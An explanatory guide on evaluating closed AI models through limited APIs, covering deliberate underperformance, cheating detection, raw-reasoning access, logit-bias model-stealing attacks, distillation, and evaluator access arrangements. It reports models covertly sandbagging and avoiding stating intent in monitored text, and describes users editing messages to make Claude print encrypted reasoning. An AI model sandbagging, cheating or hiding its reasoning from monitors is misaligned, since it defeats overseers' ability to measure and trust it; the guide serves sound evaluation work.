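Removing tools one at a time also helps explain a result. A model that can no longer read a program's source code should not be able to repair the program. If it still produces the right edit, it either memorized the answer or found it in a source it should not have had access to.

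The scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its context, is worth testing separately. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that the scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's ability does. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but an evaluator who had tried only Codex would probably have judged the model much less capable.

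#### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model may partly refuse a task by writing a vague answer, which a grader then marks as wrong. The evaluator can test for this by setting a harmless task that needs the same knowledge. If the model reliably repairs a flaw but fails to write a demonstration of it, unwillingness is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

A model that underperforms on purpose may do so on both tasks. Three comparisons can raise suspicion:

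- Tell the model in some runs that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use, and in others that the score has no consequences. A lower score in the first group suggests strategic behaviour.
- Remove signs of a test, such as the conflicting date that Andon Labs noticed, and see whether the score changes.
- Compare related tasks of different difficulty. A model that solves a hard version and repeatedly fails an easy one is worth a closer look.

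None of these would catch a model that underperforms consistently and plausibly. METR also compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score with the trend from earlier models and with OpenAI's expectations, but still could not rule out deliberate underperformance.

Asking the model to reason in its visible reply is a weak substitute for its hidden reasoning, even if the provider allows it. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two in sandbagging experiments with models that knew they were being monitored. Claude Sonnet 4 underperformed covertly in 47% of cases when it reasoned in the output and 8% when it reasoned in the separate thinking section. The models tended to avoid explicitly stating their intent in text they expected others to read.

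#### Reading transcripts

People still have to read some runs from start to finish, because each of these tests is designed to detect one known problem. When METR read failed runs from an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it identified seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Excluding them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is biased, because METR corrected unfair failures but did not look for undeserved passes in the same way.

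Reading a random sample of both passes and failures avoids this bias. If a reader finds no cheating in 60 randomly chosen passes, the 3/*N* rule puts the share of all passes with detectable cheating below about 5%. Cheating that leaves no trace in the log could be more common.

### A trial on an open-weight model

An evaluator can estimate how much a summary leaves out by running the same kind of task on an open-weight model, whose raw reasoning is available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good candidate because OpenAI put no direct pressure on its reasoning during training. *Lie to Me* also reports a large gap between the model's reasoning and its answers, so a poor summary could lose a lot.

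1. Create runs with known causes. For example, fine-tune a copy of the model on some of the solutions, leave the hidden tests readable, cut the budget, break a tool, or instruct the model to fail on purpose. Keep some runs unchanged, and use them to check that each change really altered the result.
2. Have a second model summarise the raw reasoning at about a fifth of its length. Do not tell it which causes the evaluator is looking for, because a provider's summariser wouldn't know either.
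3. Prepare three versions of each run, with the log alone, the log and the summary, and the log and the raw reasoning. Give them to different readers and ask each to choose the most likely explanation.
4. Compare how often the readers are right with each version, both overall and for each cause.

The trial has 120 runs, 20 for each of the five causes and 20 unchanged. Suppose readers identify the cause in 96 runs from the raw reasoning and in 78 from the summary. If they identified it only from the raw reasoning in 24 runs and only from the summary in six, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. That would be clear evidence that readers identify the cause less often from the summary. With only 20 runs per cause, the trial can show that readers of the summary miss one cause entirely, but it can't detect a small difference for a single cause.

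When a model follows an instruction to fail, its raw reasoning will often mention the instruction, as the commentary did in *Terminal Wrench*. Readers will therefore find these runs easier to identify than spontaneous underperformance. The evaluator can remove the mentions or report these runs separately.

The results will transfer only partly to a hosted model, because its provider uses a different summariser and may have trained the model's reasoning differently. But if readers can't recognise deliberate underperformance from summaries of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, where the evaluator knows it occurred, then the absence of any sign of it in a hosted model's summaries is no reason to rule it out.

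## Judging the reasons providers give for withholding outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have explained some of their restrictions but not others. In the table, "none" means we had found no public explanation from the provider by early December 2026.

| Withheld output | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None for current reasoning models | None | None, though staff called the omission intentional |
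| Temperature and top-p | None | Advice to use prompts instead | The model manages its own sampling |
| Raw reasoning | Monitoring, user experience and competition | Copying and other misuse | None |

A reason to withhold an output from the public may not apply to a few vetted evaluators. The provider knows who they are, can log their requests and can hold them to a contract.

### Theft of model details

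Token probabilities can reveal parts of the network. For each new token, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the list, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Some Llama models have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

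Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three and a width of two, meaning that it condenses each prompt into two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its last layer gives "yes" a score of *a*, "no" a score of *b* and "maybe" a score of *a* − 2*b*. One prompt might produce scores of 2, 1 and 0, and another 3, 1 and 1. Plotted in three dimensions, all possible scores lie on one plane. An outsider who collects the scores for a few prompts will notice that the third can always be calculated from the other two. The outsider then learns the width and the last layer's rule, but not whether the model's internal numbers are *a* and *b* or some mixture of them.

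Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. They collected token scores for more prompts than the model's width and counted how many of the resulting lists were linearly independent. The interface returned scores for only the five most likely tokens, so they used token bias to get the rest. Adding a large bias to four chosen tokens puts them in the top five with the token that is normally most likely, and subtracting the bias gives their original scores relative to that token's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

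Recovering the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the exact width for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, worked on the same weakness at the same time and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 and adjusted it because widths are usually powers of two.

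The known harm from these attacks was small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm to providers, because customers could use the same calculation to detect unannounced model changes.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. In March 2024, users noticed that OpenAI had begun reporting probabilities from before any token bias was applied, so a bias could no longer be used to reveal hidden values. OpenAI evidently did not consider theft a sufficient reason to withdraw token probabilities altogether, since it still returned them for GPT-4.1 in 2025 and still does for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off.

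Even without token bias, log-probabilities reveal something about how a provider runs its model. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to work out the number format of a model's scores from a single request. A log-probability is a token's score minus a constant that all the tokens share, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two scores. Suppose a format allows only multiples of 0.25, and three scores are 3, 2.25 and 1. The log-probabilities are about −0.475, −1.225 and −2.475, and the gaps between them are 0.75 and 1.25, both multiples of 0.25. With 20 values, the gaps are very unlikely to fit most formats by chance.

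Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The score format is weak evidence about the rest of the network, which may use other formats. An evaluator could use the score format to notice that a provider has moved to less precise arithmetic, which costs less to run.

Token probabilities can also expose a customer's confidential instructions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes a method that recovers a hidden prompt from the probabilities over several generated tokens. This is a real concern for a public interface, but much less of one when an evaluator tests the model without anyone else's prompt.

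The risk of model theft is a better reason to remove the token bias setting than to remove token probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering the full scores from an interface without a bias setting. With a bias setting but no probabilities, an attacker can still find the scores by adjusting the bias until the chosen token changes. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this attack took 3.7 requests per score, about 15 times as many as when probabilities were available. They also suggested that free control of temperature and top-k might leak scores, but they did not test this. Raw reasoning is text and contains no scores.

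None of this justifies withholding token probabilities from vetted evaluators. Finding GPT-3.5 Turbo's width took up to 40 million requests, while the calibration test suggested earlier takes about 3,000, so a provider could tell the two apart from its logs.

### Copying by training on outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and competitors can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts against Gemini.

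Anthropic's argument is about safety as well as competition. A copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards. Raw reasoning should be especially useful to a copier, because it shows how the model reached an answer and provides thousands of tokens to train on. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason for encrypting the reasoning the API returns.

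Encryption alone did not keep Claude's reasoning hidden, because users could edit earlier messages in a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print it. For its newer models, Anthropic therefore checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages match those that produced the reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

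The check also interferes with a useful experiment, in which an evaluator changes one earlier detail of a half-finished run, such as a sentence suggesting that the task is a test, to see whether the model then acts differently. The API now returns an error after such an edit unless the evaluator lets it drop the affected reasoning. If the evaluator allows this, the model continues without that reasoning, and any difference in the result could come from the edit or the missing reasoning.

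Anthropic's figures give only indirect evidence of how much raw reasoning helps someone copying a model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and its campaign targeted coding and tool use, which are visible in ordinary replies and tool calls. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also focused on such abilities at first, but it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's 150,000 included prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. About four-fifths of the traffic therefore came from a campaign that had no obvious need for hidden reasoning.

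These proportions probably understate the value of the raw reasoning, since the companies could collect only what the interface offered. Two of them took the trouble to reconstruct it, which suggests that they valued it. But Anthropic has not published a comparison between models trained on raw reasoning and models trained on answers alone, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the restriction provides.

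Token probabilities could help a copier too. In the three-token example from the first section, a single reply might show only that the model chose "yes", while the probabilities would also show how close "no" and "maybe" came. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for withholding them in its statements. It has never sold token probabilities, and the 16 million exchanges took place without them. The argument for withholding temperature is even weaker, because a copier can collect plenty of good training text at the default setting.

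With vetted evaluators, the main risk is that the outputs might leak. An evaluation of 1,000 runs is far smaller than even DeepSeek's campaign, but a thousand well-chosen reasoning texts might still be useful for training. That risk justifies controls on how evaluators store the text, but it is a poor reason to refuse them access altogether. OpenAI has already let METR read raw reasoning.

Anthropic has some reason to be wary of people who merely say they are researchers. It found that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups. But a provider can sign a contract with a named organisation instead of relying on a form that anyone can fill in.

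Anthropic already treats some users differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The version for vetted partners has looser limits on what it will do, but it does not return more information. Anthropic's documentation, for instance, lists the same restrictions on sampling and raw reasoning for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2.

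Measures against copying can affect an evaluation even when the evaluator wants only text. Anthropic lists large volumes, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as the signs of a distillation campaign, and a benchmark run many times has all three. Withholding token probabilities strengthens the resemblance, because evaluators then have to send hundreds of requests instead of one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit training. If such a safeguard altered replies to an evaluator by mistake, the score would be wrong.

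Evaluators need to know about such changes, as a related case shows. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced it would covertly limit Fable 5's help with some work on developing frontier models, using methods such as altering the prompt. After strong criticism, Anthropic made the intervention visible within 48 hours. If the original plan had stood, someone evaluating the model's AI research skills could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model's ability.

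### OpenAI's argument about monitoring

OpenAI gave a different reason for hiding raw reasoning when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, argued as follows:

1. A company can monitor a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation or other misbehaviour, provided the reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answer.
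2. Training the reasoning to follow content rules or please readers would undermine this, because the model could learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better.
3. OpenAI should therefore leave the reasoning free of such training.
4. Untrained reasoning may contain text that OpenAI would not want a product to show its users, so OpenAI should hide it.

The second step fits the evidence on training against "bad thoughts" in the previous section.

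The last step is weaker, since displaying text doesn't by itself train a model, though it could affect training indirectly. If customers saw offensive or confused reasoning, their complaints would give OpenAI a commercial motive to clean it up. Their ratings of replies might also be used in training and reward reasoning that reads well. Hiding the text removes both pressures, which is a sensible precaution for a consumer product.

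OpenAI later showed that a company can disclose a model's reasoning without training that reasoning to look presentable. It did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. Anthropic also used to return the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The argument supports giving evaluators access more than it supports refusing it. Unaltered reasoning is valuable because someone can check it, and at present mostly the provider can, though it has the strongest commercial interest in a good result. Evaluators are not customers, and their reading doesn't feed into ratings. A published report that quotes an alarming passage might create some pressure to clean up the reasoning, but the provider can agree in advance not to train against passages that evaluators flag.

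OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among the factors it had weighed. Competitive advantage is the commercial version of the distillation argument, and it would still apply if the monitoring argument failed. Neither the monitoring argument nor user experience is a reason to hide the answer's token probabilities or fix the temperature.

### Sampling settings as a poor control

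Google's stated reasons changed as it phased out the settings. At first, it justified its warning about looping at lower temperatures by saying that Gemini 3's reasoning was optimised for a temperature of 1.0. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* goes further, saying the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". The guide advises users who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

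Google doesn't explain what managing its own sampling involves. It may only mean that Google has chosen fixed values. But if the system adjusts the temperature from one prompt or token to the next, an evaluator can't correct frequencies for it using the method in the first section.

Anthropic's reasons are harder to establish. AI Beat (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the settings a poor way to control output and prompts more reliable. But it quotes Anthropic's migration guide only for the instruction to omit the settings and use prompting, so the explanation may be AI Beat's own interpretation. Anthropic's main page on reasoning says that the API rejects the settings but doesn't explain why.

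This is plausible advice for people who build products. A developer who wants a formal tone or a shorter reply will usually do better to ask for it than to lower the temperature. In some studies of small open models, temperature also barely changed average accuracy. Google has far more data on its own models and may well have seen lower temperatures cause loops.

For an evaluator, a model that starts looping at a temperature of 0.3 is a finding, and the evaluator may want to know whether its refusals fail there too. Prompts can't replace the settings, because a system instruction such as "be consistent" changes the text being tested and the system still draws each token at random.

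The top-p setting is the clearest example of a restriction that prompting can't get around. Anthropic documents a default top-p of 0.99 on its newer models and rejects requests to raise it to 1. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 99.5%. That token alone exceeds the cutoff, so the system discards every other token at that step. Without the cutoff, the model would start differently in one run out of 200, but repeating the same prompt will never show this.

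Poor control is a reason to discourage a setting but doesn't explain why a provider would block it. For Gemini 3, Google dealt with the same problem by keeping the setting working and adding a warning. Google may have had other motives for the block. *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer's post on Google's forum, assumes that Google acted for safety and proposes a limited temperature range for free users and full control for verified ones. Google's guides do not mention safety as a reason, so there is no stated safety argument to weigh against the proposal.

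The stated reasons don't apply to token probabilities or raw reasoning. Providers could make a similar argument about token probabilities, since the probability of a reasoning model's final answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. That would be a fair reason not to prioritise the feature for customers, but it wouldn't justify refusing an evaluator who wants to detect changes in the model or study its reasoning token by token.

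### Narrower measures

Providers could protect most of what they want to protect without withholding these outputs entirely. Some of the measures below would suit all customers, but those for raw reasoning make sense only for named accounts.

| Measure | What it protects | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Return token probabilities without the effect of token bias, and with slight random noise | The model's width, last layer and number format | Measure calibration with reasoning off, and track changes in the model |
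| Return probabilities only for the answer options | The same, plus most of the value for copying | Measure calibration on multiple-choice questions with reasoning off |
| Accept a few temperatures, and a top-p of 1, from named accounts | The quality of the ordinary product | Test best-of-many performance and rare behaviour under other settings |
| Show raw reasoning for a limited number of runs | Most of the text a copier would want | Look for cheating and deliberate underperformance |
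| Run the evaluator's monitor on the provider's servers and return only its ratings | All of the reasoning text | Count suspicious runs, without reading them |

A little noise would barely hinder evaluators. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the log-probability would typically move a probability of 0.62 to somewhere between 0.59 and 0.65, a change too small to matter in a calibration plot with ten-point bins. In the earlier change-detection example, it would roughly double the 19 requests needed for each version. An attacker could average the noise away by repeating requests, so the provider would also need a rate limit.

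Rounding is a less dependable way to hide the number format. Log-probabilities rounded to two decimal places would still be precise enough for calibration, but they could also reveal the format, because the steps between values in a 16-bit format are wider than 0.01 for scores above 2.

The change detection method that Chauvin and colleagues developed requires an interface to return log-probabilities for only one token after one fixed prompt. This would be of little help to someone trying to steal or copy the model.

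Carlini and colleagues point out that rate limits are hard to apply on a public interface. An attacker can spread requests over many fake accounts, and tracking everyone's requests to catch this creates a privacy problem. Neither difficulty arises when the limits apply only to a few known evaluators.

Giving an evaluator limited access to raw reasoning would not need much new machinery. For some of its models, Anthropic already ties each piece of encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it, and checks the account when deciding whether the model may use the text. It could probably use the same check to release readable text to one evaluator for, say, 200 randomly chosen runs. If a reader found no sign of cheating in those 200, the 3/*N* rule would put the rate of detectable cheating below about 1.5%. Running a monitor on the provider's servers would cover every run, but the evaluator,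 unlike METR's reviewers, could not read the flagged runs to rule out false alarms.

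## Obtaining fuller access and reporting what was missing

An evaluator who needs more than the ordinary interface returns can ask the provider for it. A narrow request is probably easier to grant, so each item should name one measurement and the smallest extra output needed for it. The last column of the table shows what the evaluator can still report if the provider refuses.

| Measurement | Least access that supports it | What text alone supports instead |
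|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the model's own probabilities on multiple-choice questions | Probabilities for the answer options | Calibration of stated confidence and agreement rates |
| Probability that the model writes a particular text | Total log-probability of a text the evaluator supplies | An upper bound from repeated runs |
| Best-of-many performance and rare behaviour under other settings | A few temperatures, and a top-p of 1 | Results at the provider's settings |
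| Why the model passed or failed | Raw reasoning for selected transcripts | Causes that show in the tool-call log or when the task changes |
| A score that others can reproduce | A fixed model version | A score for the days of testing |

Evaluators should first ask the provider to keep the model version fixed, because every other result is hard to interpret if the model changes partway through. Fixing the version reveals nothing new about the model, although the provider has to keep an older version running. The provider should agree to fix the system prompt, filters and sampling settings as well as the weights, for long enough that someone else can repeat the test.

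The first two rows are simplest for a model that answers without reasoning. The provider of a reasoning model would have to average the probability over many chains of reasoning, but could do so without showing them.

Scoring a supplied text gives an evaluator the probabilities of words the model would rarely choose. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A researcher can test whether the model's predictions reflect what is physically possible by comparing the probabilities of "leaves", an unusual filling that would work, and "water", which wouldn't, even if neither is the model's most likely word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that has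 returned probabilities for words the user chooses.

### Writing the request

Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs of the file-sharing task described earlier and wants to know how often the model cheats. One item in the request might contain:

- Output: the raw reasoning for up to 180 finished runs.
- Selection: 150 runs that the evaluator draws at random, and up to 30 others that look suspicious in the tool-call log.
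- Purpose: to estimate how often the model cheats without leaving a trace in the log.
- Handling: two named people read the text on the provider's computers. They may quote short passages once the provider has checked them for trade secrets.
- If refused: the report will state that its cheating rate covers only what the log reveals.

The evaluator should choose the runs after they finish, so that the provider can't treat them differently. If readers find no cheating in the 150 random runs, the rate of detectable cheating is below about 2%. The suspicious runs can't go into that estimate, because the evaluator picked them for looking bad, but they are the most useful for learning how the model cheats. Stating in the request how a refusal would limit the evaluation shows the provider what is at stake and makes it harder for the evaluator to quietly omit that limitation later.

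A fact about the system can sometimes substitute for an output. For example, an evaluator who can't change top-p but learns that it is 0.99 knows that repeated runs can't show the least likely tokens. Charnock and colleagues treat a provider's disclosure of sampling parameters as separate from control over them. The evaluator can also ask which filters were active, whether training put pressure on the model's reasoning, and whether the provider's own tests contradict the evaluator's findings. OpenAI gave METR an assurance on that last point for GPT-5.

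Evaluators should also request enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Evaluators who lack token probabilities need even more time because they have to repeat runs, particularly if their account has a low rate limit.

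### Ways to provide the access

A provider can sign a contract to give extra outputs to a named organisation that accepts limits on who sees them. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each person opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises. The contract must also specify who controls the report. Even if the provider can remove confidential details, the evaluator should keep the right to say that the provider removed them and whether the conclusions depended on them.

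A separate research endpoint would return the extra outputs to approved accounts while the weights stay on the provider's servers. It suits outputs that many evaluators need, because the provider builds it only once. But the endpoint might not match the product if it runs an older version or has different filters. An evaluator can compare the two by running the same 200 questions five times each on both. In the evenly spread example from the section on repeatable scores, a gap of more than about 3.6 points would suggest a real difference.

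The provider can also run the test itself and return only the results. Raw reasoning then stays inside the company, but the evaluator can't see whether someone repeated a disappointing run or left out a few transcripts. Spot checks help a little. For example, if the provider reports a probability of 0.62 for an answer option, and the public endpoint can run the same model without reasoning at a temperature of 1, that option should appear in about 55% to 69% of 200 draws. The evaluator also has to hand over the test questions, which the provider could later use in training.

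Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in March 2025 that external evaluation needs technical means to protect both the provider and the evaluator. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could process the provider's model and the evaluator's questions without showing either to the other party. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider prove that it ran an agreed calculation on a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues expect that these tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale, and note that enclaves still need all parties online at once.

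For the outputs in the table, a contract and a research endpoint would probably be enough. A few thousand probabilities or 180 transcripts are much easier to protect than the weights, so there is little reason to wait for better cryptography.

### Whether text access can support an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and others, 2024), which defined the access levels in the first section, is usually cited for the view that evaluators need more than inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues draw on it for much of their case. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the evaluator thinks to try. Text-only methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

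Backdoors are especially hard to find by sampling. If only one sequence of four tokens triggers a backdoor, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. An evaluator with the weights can instead look for traces of the trigger inside the network, or train a copy of the model further to bring out hidden behaviour, though neither method is certain to work.

One objection to deeper access is that it could expose more of the model's design and takes staff time to arrange. Charnock and colleagues accept both points but think providers can manage them, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

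Developers also argue that the right level of access depends on the purpose. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for leading AI developers, supports such assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that black-box access may be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. However, the phrase "where appropriate" leaves open who decides when an assessment is appropriate.

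More access, for example to token probabilities, also can't make up for tests that are too easy. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through the API in June, the model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that the results could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set such a limit by testing alone.

The argument against black-box audits is strongest when an audit is meant to show that a danger is absent. A single transcript can prove that a model can write a working cyberattack, and repeated sampling is the right way to measure how often customers see a common behaviour. But an evaluator who sees no cyberattack learns only that the model didn't produce one with the prompts, settings and number of runs tested.

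### What the EU Code and the evaluators' standard ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks signatory companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. The Code is more specific about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations. During a long evaluation, however, the provider may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results for an earlier version.

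AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's access standard, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 indicates some methods that might be sufficient but doesn't specify when an evaluator needs a particular one. The standard therefore doesn't settle when a provider must give an evaluator log-probabilities or raw reasoning.

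The AEF-1 wording is still useful in a request because it ties access to what is being measured. Text isn't enough to assess the calibration of a model's token probabilities. But it is all an evaluator needs to study the confidence a model states, so the standard doesn't support asking for more in that case.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the Code's wording more concrete. They match black-box access with "best practice", grey-box access with "the state of the art" and white-box access with "more innovative" processes. Because they class raw reasoning as black-box access, an evaluator can request it as part of "best practice" but has to cite "the state of the art" to request log-probabilities and control over sampling. This matching is their interpretation, and a provider could dispute it.

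### Evaluators' access in 2026

METR worked under several arrangements with Anthropic in 2026. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, published in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days, half the period in the EU Code. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

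Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did no such testing for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

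Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that withheld material can change what a reader concludes.

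Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish safety-relevant information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see this information and report their reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

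In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

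The redactions matter because Anthropic and METR did not fully agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked Anthropic to show the unredacted assessment in confidence to the UK House of Commons committee he chairs. Anthropic had already declined to share the full version. Byrne accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this does not justify withholding it from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. A second confidential reader could at least check whether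 the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly to the company. Cotra concedes that full openness isn't possible. Cotra worked on a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the report on it described the methods but did not include the prompts or code.

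Fuller access can make an evaluation more accurate but harder for readers to check. Anyone with an account can try to repeat a test that uses only text, but almost nobody can repeat one that uses internal documents. An evaluator with both kinds of evidence should report the text-only results separately and include the prompts if they are safe to publish.

### What a closed model can establish

Michaelov and colleagues ask which scientific conclusions researchers can draw from a closed model, which they define as a system that takes in text and returns text but hides the processing in between. Their summary table, reworded here, compares closed models with open-weight ones.

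| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if the version problem is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if the researcher can also separate the model from the system around it | Yes |
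| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if the provider also releases the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internals | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

A model's name may refer to different systems at different times. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Providers could reduce this problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable period and assuring users that they have done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this.

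Even with a fixed version, a score reflects the whole system, and the researcher can't tell whether or how a hidden system prompt, a filter, a web search or the sampling settings affected it. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way around this at present. They would still accept evaluations and comparisons of complete commercial products if the version were fixed, as long as the researcher did not try to explain why one did better.

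Missing information limits which questions researchers can study. A doctor would want to know the probability a model assigns to the second and third possible diagnoses, and the percentages it states in its answer are an unreliable substitute. Researchers who test grammar would similarly like to compare the probabilities of a correct sentence and an almost identical incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct tests its ability to answer questions about language, which may make larger and more heavily trained models look better at grammar than they are.

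The paper concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison and explanation, and recommends that researchers use an open-weight model whenever they can. That advice doesn't help someone who has to judge a particular hosted product, because testing a different model wouldn't evaluate that product. The paper makes an exception for research into how deployed systems affect people, and most external safety evaluations have a similar purpose.

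It also goes too far in suggesting that findings apply reliably only to the runs tested. The monitoring study by Chauvin and others found no suspected changes on the OpenAI endpoints it followed. A result from a dated version is good evidence about that version the next day, but much weaker evidence about the model behind that name a year later.

### Writing the report

The report should state each limitation next to the result it affects. If the summary gives a cheating rate and an appendix explains that nobody saw the raw reasoning, most readers will remember only the rate. The report should also list what the evaluator requested and did not receive, with the provider's reason if it gave one. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the provider refused to share an output or the evaluator never asked for it.

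The report should specify whether "visible reasoning" means the raw text or a summary. "The model refused" is wrong if a filter stopped the request before it reached the model. If the evaluator can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, "the service returned a refusal" is accurate.

An evaluation report should state whether the provider could edit, redact or veto it, whether the provider did so, and whether any conclusion depends on something the provider removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states near the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. When important evidence is missing, the evaluator can still describe its general type and which way it pointed, if the contract allows it.

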